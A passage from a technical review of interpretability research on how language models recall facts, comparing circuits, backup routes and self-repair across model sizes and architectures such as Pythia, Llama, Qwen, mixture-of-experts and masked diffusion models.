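| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" | 0.72 |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | a number above 32 | 0.9 |
| Gendered-Pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" | 0.6 |

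Every model except the smallest reached about the same performance by the end of training, and most learned each task after a similar amount of text. Extra size stopped helping at some point, and on indirect object identification, the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned no faster than the 160-million-parameter model.

Tigges and colleagues compared the algorithm itself across sizes only for indirect object identification. In Pythia 160M, it has three steps:

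1. Induction heads, which recognise repeated patterns, supply information about the name that occurs twice ("John").
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from that name.
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the final position, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

The researchers tested whether other models used the same steps by removing the heads responsible for each step. They divided the resulting effect by the effect of removing every part that could have fed into it. This ratio was mostly above 50 per cent in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70 per cent for the last step. The larger models also used duplicate-token heads, which detect repeated words. The circuit in Pythia 160M lacked these heads.

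The larger models use the smaller model's algorithm. But the researchers worked out the steps in Pythia 160M and then looked for them in the other models, and a score of 50 per cent is low enough that the larger models could easily have additional steps that the smallest one doesn't.

The individual heads were less stable than the algorithm. In Pythia 160M, one name-mover head in layer 4 suddenly stopped performing that function after about 30 billion tokens of training, but the model could still do the task and the three steps remained. This is another reason to compare heads by their function rather than their position in the model.

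The finding that larger models have larger circuits has weaker support. Pythia has only six sizes between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. With six data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and only the correlation for the Greater-Than task does. The averages also include early points in training, when the models could hardly do the tasks. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits at those points mean little.

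A circuit can also grow while becoming a smaller share of the model. Pythia 160M has 156 attention heads and MLPs, while Pythia 2.8B has 1,056. If a circuit had three times as many of these components in the larger model, its share of the network would be less than half what it was in the smaller one. The extra components could mean that the larger model has added steps, divided the same steps among more heads, or acquired backup routes, which the next section discusses.

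None of the four tasks involves recalling a stored fact about a subject. In indirect object identification, the answer is already in the prompt. The other three tasks require knowledge of grammar, numbers or names. Gendered-Pronoun is the closest to factual recall, because it relies on an association stored in the model's parameters, such as Paul usually being a man's name. However, Tigges and colleagues didn't compare the algorithm for this task across model sizes.

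The Pythia results make it more likely that two models recall a fact in the same way if both can recall it, but they provide little evidence about facts that only the larger model can recall. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do and that larger models don't do much better, whereas in Llama 2 the larger models could recall birth years that the smaller ones couldn't. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

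Later work has extended this kind of comparison to larger models, though again not to facts. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses activation patching to study syntax in Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion. The same design would suit factual recall well.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

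Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested whether circuit analysis still works in a much larger network. They examined Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, as it answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a common knowledge test. The model has to work out which option is right and then produce the matching letter. The researchers studied only the second step and left knowledge retrieval for later work.

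Less than 1 per cent of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLPs (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80 per cent of the total positive direct contribution to the score of the correct letter. Some of the heads attended to the letter of the correct option and copied it to the output.

This 80 per cent can't be compared with the threshold that Tigges and colleagues used. Their threshold is the share of the model's performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is corrupted, while Lieberum and colleagues added up direct contributions to a score, which mostly identifies parts at the end of a pathway. Such a sum can miss parts like one head in layer 24, at a relative depth of 0.30, whose effect was mostly indirect because it moved information about the correct option to the final token, where the letter-copying heads used it. The 45 parts are therefore not a complete circuit, and they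 don't show whether circuits keep growing beyond 2.8 billion parameters.

Lieberum and colleagues also couldn't compare this circuit with one in a smaller Chinchilla model. When they scored answers by letter, the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters got 25 and 26 per cent right, which is about chance, compared with 68 per cent for the largest. When they scored the 7-billion-parameter model by the text of the answer, it got 32 per cent right. It also failed an artificial version of the task that only required picking the letter of a given option, with no factual knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter model could evidently retrieve some answers that it couldn't give as a letter. Anyone who used these questions to compare its factual recall with the largest model's could easily conclude that it had no route to a fact when it had actually failed to pick the matching letter.

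## Do larger models have more backup routes?

Nobody has shown that larger models have more backup routes to a fact. Researchers have found backups of some kind in models from about 100 million to 8 billion parameters, but they have rarely tested whether redundancy grows with size. Backups may therefore explain why bigger Pythia models have larger circuits, but this is not established. The uncertainty affects every comparison of pathways, because a backup can make an important part of a model look unimportant.

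### How a backup hides a pathway

Suppose that one attention head in a small model supplies "Paris". The answer's probability is 0.90 with the head and 0.10 without it, so removing the head has an effect of 0.80. In a larger model, heads A and B can each supply the answer:

| Working heads | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.90 |
| A only | 0.89 |
| B only | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

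Removing head A lowers the probability by 0.02 and removing head B lowers it by 0.01, but removing both lowers it by 0.80. A researcher who removed one head at a time would conclude that neither matters, and perhaps that the larger model recalls the fact somewhere else.

Restoration has the opposite problem. If neither head works in the corrupted run, restoring A alone adds 0.79 and restoring B alone adds 0.78. These sum to 1.57, almost twice the total effect, so each head seems to produce nearly all of it.

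*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) calls a pair of heads an OR gate if either one is enough, and an AND gate if the model needs both. If larger models in a family had more backups, their mediators would therefore appear weaker when tested by removal, but not when tested by restoration.

Some backups are harder to see than others. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) distinguishes overdetermination, where two sufficient causes act at once, from preemption, where one cause stops the other from acting. A researcher can see B's contribution in a normal run if A and B both raise the score of "Paris", but not if B acts only when A is missing.

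### The hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair during factual recall in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Self-repair occurs when later parts of a model compensate for a removed part. The researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways, using 1,209 prompts. A layer's direct contribution is what the layer itself adds to the top answer's score. Its total effect is how much that score drops when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let all later layers respond.

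For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct contribution. It should be at least as large, since later layers also lose an input they may need. When the researchers removed the attention output of layer 18, for instance, attention in layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the top answer's score, also lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

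Earlier work on GPT-2 small found backup heads and suggested dropout as the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which could teach the network to work when parts are missing. But Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so its backup behavior must have another cause.

McGrath and colleagues tested only one model. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at six, ranging from GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M to Llama 7B. They removed single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. Their measure was:

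self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 points to the right word's score and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3 points.

Self-repair appeared in the later layers of both small and large models. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes the model predicted the right word more strongly after losing a head that had supported it.

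Rushing and Nanda did not measure how recovery changes with model size, and their results show that this would be difficult. A fair comparison needs the share of a head's contribution that the model recovers after the head is removed, but many contributions are close to zero, and dividing by them produces extreme values.

### Repair without a second route

Self-repair does not prove that a model has a second route to the fact. Suppose a head adds 1 point to the right answer's score, and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. If researchers remove the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3. The formula gives 0.7 points of self-repair, although no other part has supplied the answer. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave like this in several models. In over 40 per cent of the cases they examined for one head in Llama 7B, a single neuron in the last MLP offset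 at least a tenth of the head's contribution.

Normalisation has a similar effect. Before converting the final vector into scores, the model divides it by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains is enlarged, including other parts' contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30 per cent of a head's contribution on average across many layers, though they call the figure a rough guide. The effect occurs even in the last layer of Pythia 160M, where no later head or MLP could compensate.

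According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), much apparent repair comes from parts that already oppose each other in the undamaged model. The paper studies the sentence task from the previous section, where the model must answer "Mary" and not "John". All seven heads that fitted the paper's account were already opposing other parts of the model before any damage.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026) found that whole layers also oppose each other. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, adjacent layers partly reversed each other's output. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. Removing a layer should therefore also weaken the next layer's correction, which would look like self-repair.

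GPT-2 lacks this pattern, so a comparison of a small GPT-2 model with a large Llama 3 model might show more apparent repair in the larger one because of its family rather than its size. Patrawala and colleagues found the pattern at different model sizes within the families that have it.

### Several sets of layers for one fact

The most direct evidence of backup routes to facts comes from Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They asked which layers have to process a subject's name before the model can give the answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", their method works as follows:

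1. Find the earliest layer after which the name needs no more processing. The researchers copy the name's vectors from a given layer into all later layers and check whether the model still answers "German".
2. Feed the name's initial vectors straight into a later layer. The layers in between receive vectors from "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", for which the answer is "English". If the model still answers "German", it did not need Merkel's vectors in those layers.
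3. Take the longest jump that works, then search for the next jump from there. Stop when the name needs no more processing.

In the paper's illustration, jumping to layer 5 fails, but jumping to layer 4 and then to layer 8 works. This path is minimal, meaning that the model no longer gives the answer if any layer on the path is left out. A fact can have several minimal paths, which may differ in length.

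The researchers looked for alternative routes by repeating the search without requiring the path to end by the layer found in step 1. They used 2,000 facts that each model completed correctly.

| | Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average last layer of the main path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average length of the main path, counting the initial vectors | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
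| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer of the alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Average length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

For about a third of the facts, the researchers could also join the beginning of the main path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer, so no single layer seems to hold the whole fact. Hochman and colleagues suggest this could explain why causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, since an edit may succeed by changing a step the model needs, even if the fact isn't stored there.

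For the 80 per cent figure, an alternative path only has to differ from the main one, so the two may share layers, and damage to a shared layer could block both. However, the search covers only a small fraction of the possible combinations, so Hochman and colleagues regard their count as a lower bound.

The researchers also acknowledge that the model may not normally use the deeper paths. The location of those paths depends partly on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with Merkel's own most recent vectors instead of Gates's, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average, rather than 13.9.

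Both models have about 8 billion parameters, so the experiment shows redundancy but not whether it grows with size. Qwen's main paths skipped layers more than twice as often as Llama's, so even models of the same size can differ this much.

### One route at the name, another before the answer

Overwriting an activation vector also erases whatever earlier layers put there, which makes it hard to tell whether a part of the model retrieves a fact or merely passes it on. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by replacing weights instead of activations.

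They first finetuned a model (trained it further) on about 10,000 short texts containing 1,000 sets of film facts, most of them invented, such as which two actors had starred together. They then ran the original model but used the finetuned weights for chosen tokens only. In "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", for example, the finetuned weights might process only the actor's name, or only "with". If the model could then name the co-star, the new weights at those tokens were enough to retrieve the fact. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the five most probable.

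The models did almost as well as the fully finetuned versions when they used finetuned weights only at the name and the final token, and in some cases just one of the two places was enough. When they used finetuned weights everywhere except those two places, they did about as badly as the original models.

This suggests two routes. In one, the model enriches the name's vector. In the other, which the paper calls recall, the model retrieves the fact at the final token, using a name vector that the original weights produced and that therefore lacks the fact. In Gemma and Llama, recall depended mainly on the MLPs and the attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers. The two routes are only partly backups for each other, because some answers needed both.

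Nief and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B (1.2 billion parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), Gemma 1.1 2B (2.2 billion) and Pythia 2.8B. Recall was much stronger in the Llama and Gemma models than in the other two. Llama is the smallest of the four and Pythia the largest, so this is not what we would expect if size were the main cause. The researchers suspect that newer models have more expressive attention, but the four models also differ in training data and several other features.

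The paper warns that larger models may work differently. Models may also retrieve facts learned in finetuning through different routes from those learned in the original training. When the researchers finetuned Gemma on Wikipedia articles about twenty recent films, the same two places mattered, but each route was weaker on its own.

### Is there a trend with size?

The closest thing to a direct test is *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), which measures self-repair in several sizes of Pythia and of Meta's OPT. It uses the "Mary" and "John" task, in which the answer is in the prompt. In OPT, it compares four models, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, after removing enough heads from each to cause the same initial loss of 0.5 points.

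Some of the repair comes from copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the right name's score and may do so less after the damage. This effect made up for less of the loss as model size increased, and in the largest model it made the loss slightly worse. Both the smallest and the largest OPT model still showed substantial repair overall. One form of self-repair therefore weakened with size, the opposite of what the backup hypothesis would suggest, but four models and one task that doesn't involve recall are not enough to show whether larger models have more backup routes for facts.

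Other evidence seems to suggest that larger models have more backup routes. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their prediction accuracy. Models with more layers were more robust. However, a single layer is one of 12 in GPT-2 small but one of 48 in GPT-2 XL, so we would expect the deeper model to lose less even if it had no more backups. Attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B are less specialised (covered in a later section), but this is also only indirect evidence.

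For factual recall, then, we know that redundancy exists in models with several billion parameters, but not whether it increases with size.

### Joint interventions that could measure it

To detect a backup, researchers have to remove several parts together. A simple measure for two parts is:

redundancy = effect of removing both − sum of the separate effects

In the example with heads A and B, the redundancy is 0.80 − (0.02 + 0.01) = 0.77. But probabilities can make independent heads look like backups. Suppose "Paris" scores 6 points higher than its only rival, and two independent heads each contribute 3 of those points. Removing one head lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.998 to 0.953, while removing both lowers it to 0.5, far more than the two separate drops combined. Measured in points, the separate effects are 3 and 3 and the joint effect is 6, so the redundancy is zero. Scores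 are therefore safer than probabilities for measuring redundancy.

Testing every pair takes a lot of compute. The 1,056 attention heads and MLPs in Pythia 2.8B form 557,040 pairs, and a fact may have more than two routes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reduces the work by removing the known main heads first and then measuring how much more each remaining head matters. In a test on GPT-2 small, ordinary ablation separated eight documented backup heads from other heads with a score of 0.60, while the conditional method scored 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method requires researchers to know the main heads in advance.

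Another approach is to search for the circuit twice, once by removal and once by restoration. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) classifies connections found only by restoration as OR gates, those found only by removal as AND gates, and those found by both as additive. Researchers could then compare the share of OR gates across model sizes. However, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out that a step-by-step search by restoration may keep only one input of an AND gate.

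Researchers can also remove an entire circuit and search the rest of the model for a replacement. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that handle animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, and found almost no replacement in any of four models. The search could have missed a backup spread over a much larger set of connections, according to the paper.

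Removing more parts of a model also does more unintended damage. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes separate sets of neurons that store the same fact, and at least one set has to be active for the model to recall it. Each set may also store other facts, so researchers who remove several sets together need to test unrelated facts to show that they haven't simply broken the model.

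Researchers could test the size hypothesis using facts that every Pythia model in the comparison answers correctly, removing enough of the main route in each model to cause the same initial loss. If larger models have more backup routes, they should recover more of that loss, and the recovery should disappear when researchers also remove the parts that took over. Without that second removal, researchers couldn't rule out weaker suppression or normalisation as the cause of the recovery.

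## Do differences come from size or from architecture?

The evidence so far suggests that the differences come from architecture, or at least from something that varies between model families. Researchers who compare several families at several sizes tend to find that two models from the same family resemble each other more than two models of similar size from different families. This weakens the case for size, but it doesn't show that architecture is the cause, because families also differ in training data and in how they split text into tokens, and none of these comparisons includes two models that differ in only one design feature.

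### Early attention in Qwen

The broadest comparison is *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, in which Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) examined 17 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Thirteen belong to the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The other four are Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its much larger R1 model, a process called distillation.

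For each model, Choe and colleagues took 100 facts that it completed correctly and repeated the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues, focusing on the last token of the subject. In the GPT and Llama models, restoring the early MLPs had the largest effect, as Meng and colleagues had found in GPT-2 XL in 2022. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, restoring the output of early attention layers also had a large effect. The researchers concluded that these models recall facts mainly through early attention.

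Their next test seemed to contradict this. Like Meng and colleagues, they severed either attention or the MLPs after restoring a clean vector. They did this in the layers where each part's effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored vector's effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention severed | MLPs severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
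| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on its MLPs about as much as Llama does, and it hardly depends on the attention layers that had looked important.

The two results are compatible because a component can be enough to restore part of the answer without being necessary for it. Choe and colleagues suggest that when one layer is blocked, information can travel through attention by another route. An MLP processes each token separately, so severing it directly interrupts the processing at that token. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't identify the other routes.

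They used knockout to decide between the two results. This time they set the output of five consecutive attention layers or MLPs to zero at the last subject token. They counted how many of the model's fifty top-scoring words were related to the subject, much as Geva and colleagues had done, but also accepted words with a similar meaning, as measured by a separate language model. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, the count fell sharply when they removed the early MLPs. In the two Qwen-based models in the table, it also fell sharply when they removed early attention.

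Knockout shows that early attention matters in these models, but it can't quite settle the dispute, because it differs from severing in both the intervention and the outcome measured. Severing replaced values with those from a corrupted run and measured the probability of the right answer. Knockout replaced values with zeros, which also removes whatever the layer does for every prompt, and measured how many related words the model produced. A model might lose "quarterback" and "NFL" from its top fifty words for Joe Montana and still correctly predict the sport he played.

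Early attention could also do something simpler than recalling facts, such as joining the pieces of a name before the model looks up the person. Choe and colleagues tested this explanation with 100 prompts whose subjects were each a single token. Restoring early attention still had a stronger effect in the Qwen-based models than in GPT-2 XL, so joining the pieces of a name can't fully explain the difference. With a one-token subject, an attention head can only transform that token's own vector or bring in information from the words before it.

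When Park and Jo traced the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, however, the early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token were the main site. Early attention made a secondary contribution, which it did not in Llama 3 8B. They used a different set of facts and normalised the effects, so their result doesn't directly contradict the other one. Both comparisons found an early attention contribution in Qwen that most Llama models lack, but they differ on whether it outweighs the contribution of the MLPs.

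### Different sizes within a family

The appendices to the 17-model comparison are more useful for judging the effect of size, because they repeat the tests across each family. The next table summarises which early parts mattered at the last subject token.

| Models | Restoration | Knockout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M to 1.5B) and GPT-J (6B) | MLPs, plus attention in GPT-2 Large | MLPs in most models |
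| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (1B, 3B, 8B) | MLPs | MLPs in 1B and 8B, attention in 3B |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B) | Attention and MLPs | Attention in most models |
| DeepSeek models built on Qwen (1.5B, 7B, 14B) | Attention and MLPs | Attention in 1.5B, both in 14B, inconsistent in 7B |
| DeepSeek model built on Llama (8B) | MLPs | MLPs |

None of these families moves steadily from one pattern to the other as its models grow. The largest Qwen2.5 model has 28 times as many parameters as the smallest, but restoration gives the same overall pattern in both. Among the exceptions, GPT-2 Large is between GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 XL in size, and Llama 3.2 3B is between the 1B and 8B models. If size caused their different patterns, we would expect the next larger model in each family to differ too. With 100 facts per model, some of these exceptions may be noise.

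The Llama 3B result is also a reason to be cautious about the tests, because restoration places recall in the model's early MLPs while knockout places it in early attention. Anyone who ran only the knockout test on the 1B and 3B models would have concluded that Llama switches to attention as it grows, but the 8B result contradicts that conclusion.

These results also count against Meng and colleagues' suggestion that early attention matters more in models with few layers. GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, shows a clear effect of early attention, while GPT-2 Small, with 12, and GPT-2 Medium, with 24, do not.

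The DeepSeek models offer a rough natural experiment. They all learned from the same larger model through distillation, but the 8B model started as a Llama model and the others as Qwen models. Each one mostly kept the pattern of the model it started from, so the cause of the difference between Qwen and Llama was present before distillation and survived it. The DeepSeek models are therefore not independent evidence. The 17 models come from roughly three lineages, and only one of them shows the unusual pattern.

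*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* found a similar divide in how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare two numbers. Qwen models of different sizes used a highly consistent circuit, in which a few attention heads wrote the relevant signal, while models from other families worked in qualitatively different ways. Comparing numbers doesn't require recalling a fact about a subject, so this result supports the importance of family in general more than any particular claim about factual recall.

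### Which design feature could be responsible?

Choe and colleagues compared several design features to see whether any could explain the pattern. The table leaves out the two DeepSeek models in their comparison, which have the same values as the Qwen models those two are based on.

| Model | Attention type | Attention heads | MLP width | Vocabulary | Where they place early recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
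| GPT-2 XL | Standard | 1,200 | 6,400 | 50,257 | MLPs |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Grouped-query | 512 | 8,192 | 128,256 | MLPs |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Grouped-query | 1,024 | 14,336 | 128,256 | MLPs |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Grouped-query | 336 | 8,960 | 151,936 | Attention |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Grouped-query | 1,920 | 13,824 | 152,064 | Attention |

The number of heads can't explain why Qwen differs from the other models, because the Qwen models have both the fewest and the most. MLP width can't explain it either, because Llama 3.1 8B has the widest MLPs and those of Qwen2.5 14B are nearly as wide. Vocabulary size does distinguish Qwen from the rest, but each family has its own vocabulary, so the effect of vocabulary size can't be separated from that of any other property unique to Qwen. The increase from Llama's 128,000 entries to Qwen's 152,000 is also small compared with the increase from GPT-2 to Llama, which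 made no difference.

Grouped-query attention is the most obvious candidate for an architectural explanation, because it changes the attention mechanism. A head's queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, and its values determine what it copies from them. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share each set of keys and values, called a key-value head, to save memory.

The two Llama models also have grouped-query attention, yet in these tests both recall facts through early MLPs. Grouped-query attention alone therefore can't produce the Qwen pattern. It might still contribute in combination with another feature or the training data, and Choe and colleagues think such an interaction is likely.

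### Does grouped-query attention concentrate recall?

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) makes a different claim about grouped-query attention: that it concentrates a task in very few heads, whatever the size of the model. The paper is a single-author preprint, though the machine-learning conference ICML lists it on its website. It compares three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

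The test set contains 493 facts, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. They come from ten domains, and all have one-token answers. Venkatesh removed attention heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until a model's accuracy had fallen by 80 per cent. If this takes few removals, the model concentrates the task in few heads. Venkatesh measured this once on the facts each model knew, and again on the facts all the models in its family knew.

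| Model | Total heads | Facts it knows | Heads removed, its own facts | Heads removed, 84 shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 91 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 265 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 357 | 4 | 93 |

The apparent effect of size depends on which facts are tested. On each model's own facts, recall seems to become far more concentrated as Pythia grows, with the number of heads that must be removed falling from 135 to 4. On the shared facts, the number falls and then rises again, and almost twice as many heads must be removed in the largest model as in the middle one.

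Both results for the 6.9B model can be true. An 80 per cent drop on 357 facts still leaves about 71 correct answers, and most of those could be among the 84 shared facts, which are probably the easiest because even the smallest model knows them. Venkatesh reports that the average gap in score was also larger for the shared facts, at 1.10 compared with 0.65 for all the facts the 6.9B model knows. When the gap is larger, researchers have to remove more heads before another word scores higher than the right answer. The number of heads they remove therefore depends on the model's confidence as well as on how widely it spreads the task across heads.

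The number of heads also has to be compared with the model's total. In Pythia 160M, 135 heads are 94 per cent of the total, so this result doesn't identify a circuit. It shows only that the model can still answer some easy questions with most of its attention removed. On the shared facts, the share falls to 13 per cent in the 1.4B model and 9 per cent in the 6.9B model. From the 1.4B to the 6.9B model, recall therefore becomes less concentrated by number of heads but slightly more concentrated by share.

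According to the paper's main table, a single removal was enough on both sets of facts in all three Qwen2.5 models, compared with 50 removals in Pythia 1.4B on its shared facts. There are several problems with treating this difference as strong support for the claim about grouped-query attention.

The headline comparison of 1 head with 50 is misleading, partly because the units are unequal. Removing a key-value head disables six query heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B and seven in the 0.5B and 7B models, while removing a head in Pythia disables only that head. This doesn't account for the whole difference, since six heads are still far fewer than 50.

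A more serious problem is that the important head in the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models is in layer 0, the first layer of the network. Every later layer depends on that layer's output, so damage there could ruin almost any task. Venkatesh also tested name tracking with the "Mary" and "John" task, which doesn't involve recall, and the five most important heads were again all in layer 0 in both models. They belong to the same key-value head that matters most for factual recall, so that part probably does something basic that both tasks need.

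Venkatesh did include a control for the name-tracking task, and removing a random head from the middle of the network caused no damage. This shows that the model can tolerate losing some heads, but it doesn't test whether the head in layer 0 has a special role in recalling facts. Testing that would require measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text without the layer 0 head.

Choe and colleagues' results strengthen this doubt. In the same Qwen2.5 1.5B model, the effect of restoring attention was concentrated around the fourth layer, not the first. A layer that does basic work for every task would look more important when researchers remove it than when they restore it.

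Venkatesh describes a "phase transition" in Qwen between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, where recall supposedly collapses into a single bottleneck in layer 0. However, the paper gives conflicting numbers of removals needed in the 0.5B model, the smallest Qwen model. One sentence gives eight, while the table and another sentence in the same section give one. If eight is correct, recall in Qwen does become more concentrated with size, but if one is correct, only the location changes, from layer 4 to layer 0.

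Other figures in the paper make eight heads more likely than one. Removing layer 0's attention left the 0.5B model with an accuracy of 34.5 per cent. The paper gives this as a drop of 36.4 per cent, so the original accuracy must have been about 54 per cent. Removing layers 0 and 4 together left 12.7 per cent, a drop of about 77 per cent. If removing two whole layers doesn't reach the 80 per cent threshold, removing a single head seems unlikely to. Even so, a change between two models is weak evidence for a phase transition. Stronger evidence would require testing more models around the supposed transition size.

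Venkatesh concedes that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokeniser and training method, but still calls grouped-query attention the simplest explanation. Venkatesh adds that a proper test would need matched models trained with and without it. The prompts differed too, as Pythia completed sentences while Qwen answered questions, but the preprint doesn't list this among its limitations. A question adds words and formatting for the model to process, so the format alone could change which heads matter.

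An easier test would be to apply the same procedure to Llama 3 models, which use grouped-query attention but, according to Choe and colleagues, lack Qwen's early attention pattern. If a single removal in layer 0 also destroyed recall in Llama, the claim would gain some support, provided the model could still do other tasks. Venkatesh removed only attention heads, so the experiment doesn't show whether either family relies more on its MLPs.

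### Mixture-of-experts models

In some models, the meaning of size depends on the architecture. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token. It is larger than an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model by total parameters but smaller by parameters used per token.

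In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a single expert can carry a fact. They studied the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates eight of 128 experts in each of 48 layers, and Mixtral-8x7B, which activates two of eight in each of 32. For each model, they used 256 facts and measured how much higher the right answer scored than a chosen wrong one. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the right answer was "Virginia" and the wrong one was "Milan".

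After adding noise to the subject, the researchers restored the combined output of a layer's experts at the final token. They used half of the facts to find a promising layer and a frequently active expert, then tested both on the other half. This guards against choosing an expert that did well by chance.

In Qwen3, restoring layer 44 raised the right answer's lead by 0.90 points. Restoring only expert 69 in that layer raised it by 0.46 points, or 51.4 per cent as much. The layer's other active experts had much smaller effects on average. When the researchers inserted expert 69's contribution from a prompt about a different fact, the lead didn't recover, so the expert evidently carried information specific to the prompt.

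The 51.4 per cent is expert 69's share of what layer 44 restores, not of the total loss caused by the noise. In a related check on the same facts, the noise lowered the right answer's lead by an average of 5.7 points. Restoring layer 44 recovered about 16 per cent of that loss, and restoring expert 69 recovered about 8 per cent. Restoring the expert did not make the right answer the model's top choice in any of the test cases.

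In Mixtral, the selected layer, 19, recovered 0.46 points, but the selected expert recovered only 0.10 and did worse than the other active expert. Together, the two experts did better than random pairs by an average of 0.30 points. So the useful unit in Mixtral was a pair of experts, while in Qwen3 it was at least partly a single expert.

Mixtral has fewer experts, and each processes a larger share of the tokens, which might explain why none specialises in the same way. But Lu and colleagues treat the models as two case studies, because they also differ in training data, tokeniser and the facts that passed the selection. The experiment covers only the final token, where models extract or complete the answer, so it doesn't show whether experts at the last subject token enrich the subject as early MLPs do in ordinary models.

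### Masked diffusion models

Masked diffusion models allow a closer comparison because researchers can match them to ordinary language models in size and depth. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps.

Park and Jo compared two main pairs of models. They paired LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, with Llama 3 8B. They paired Dream, which has 7 billion parameters, with the Qwen2.5 model of the same size, a particularly close match because Dream's training started from Qwen2.5's weights. They ran the usual causal tracing with eight blanks after the prompt and read the answer's probability at the first blank.

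Restoring the early site, which all four models share, recovered much less of the answer in the diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, than in Llama and Qwen. Differences in confidence could have explained part of this gap, because in every model the effect was stronger for the facts with the highest original probability than for those with the lowest. The researchers therefore grouped the facts by that probability and compared the models within each group. LLaDA's peak effect was still only 18 to 57 per cent of Llama's, and Dream's was 41 to 72 per cent of Qwen's.

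Park and Jo conclude that the diffusion models spread recall over more layers and tokens. Estimates from the model's gradients and the removal of ten MLPs at a time both supported the location of the early site. Park and Jo also traced three more pairs, including GPT-2 Medium and a diffusion model built from it. In that diffusion model, the MLP effect still peaked in the early layers, but at the first subject token instead of the last.

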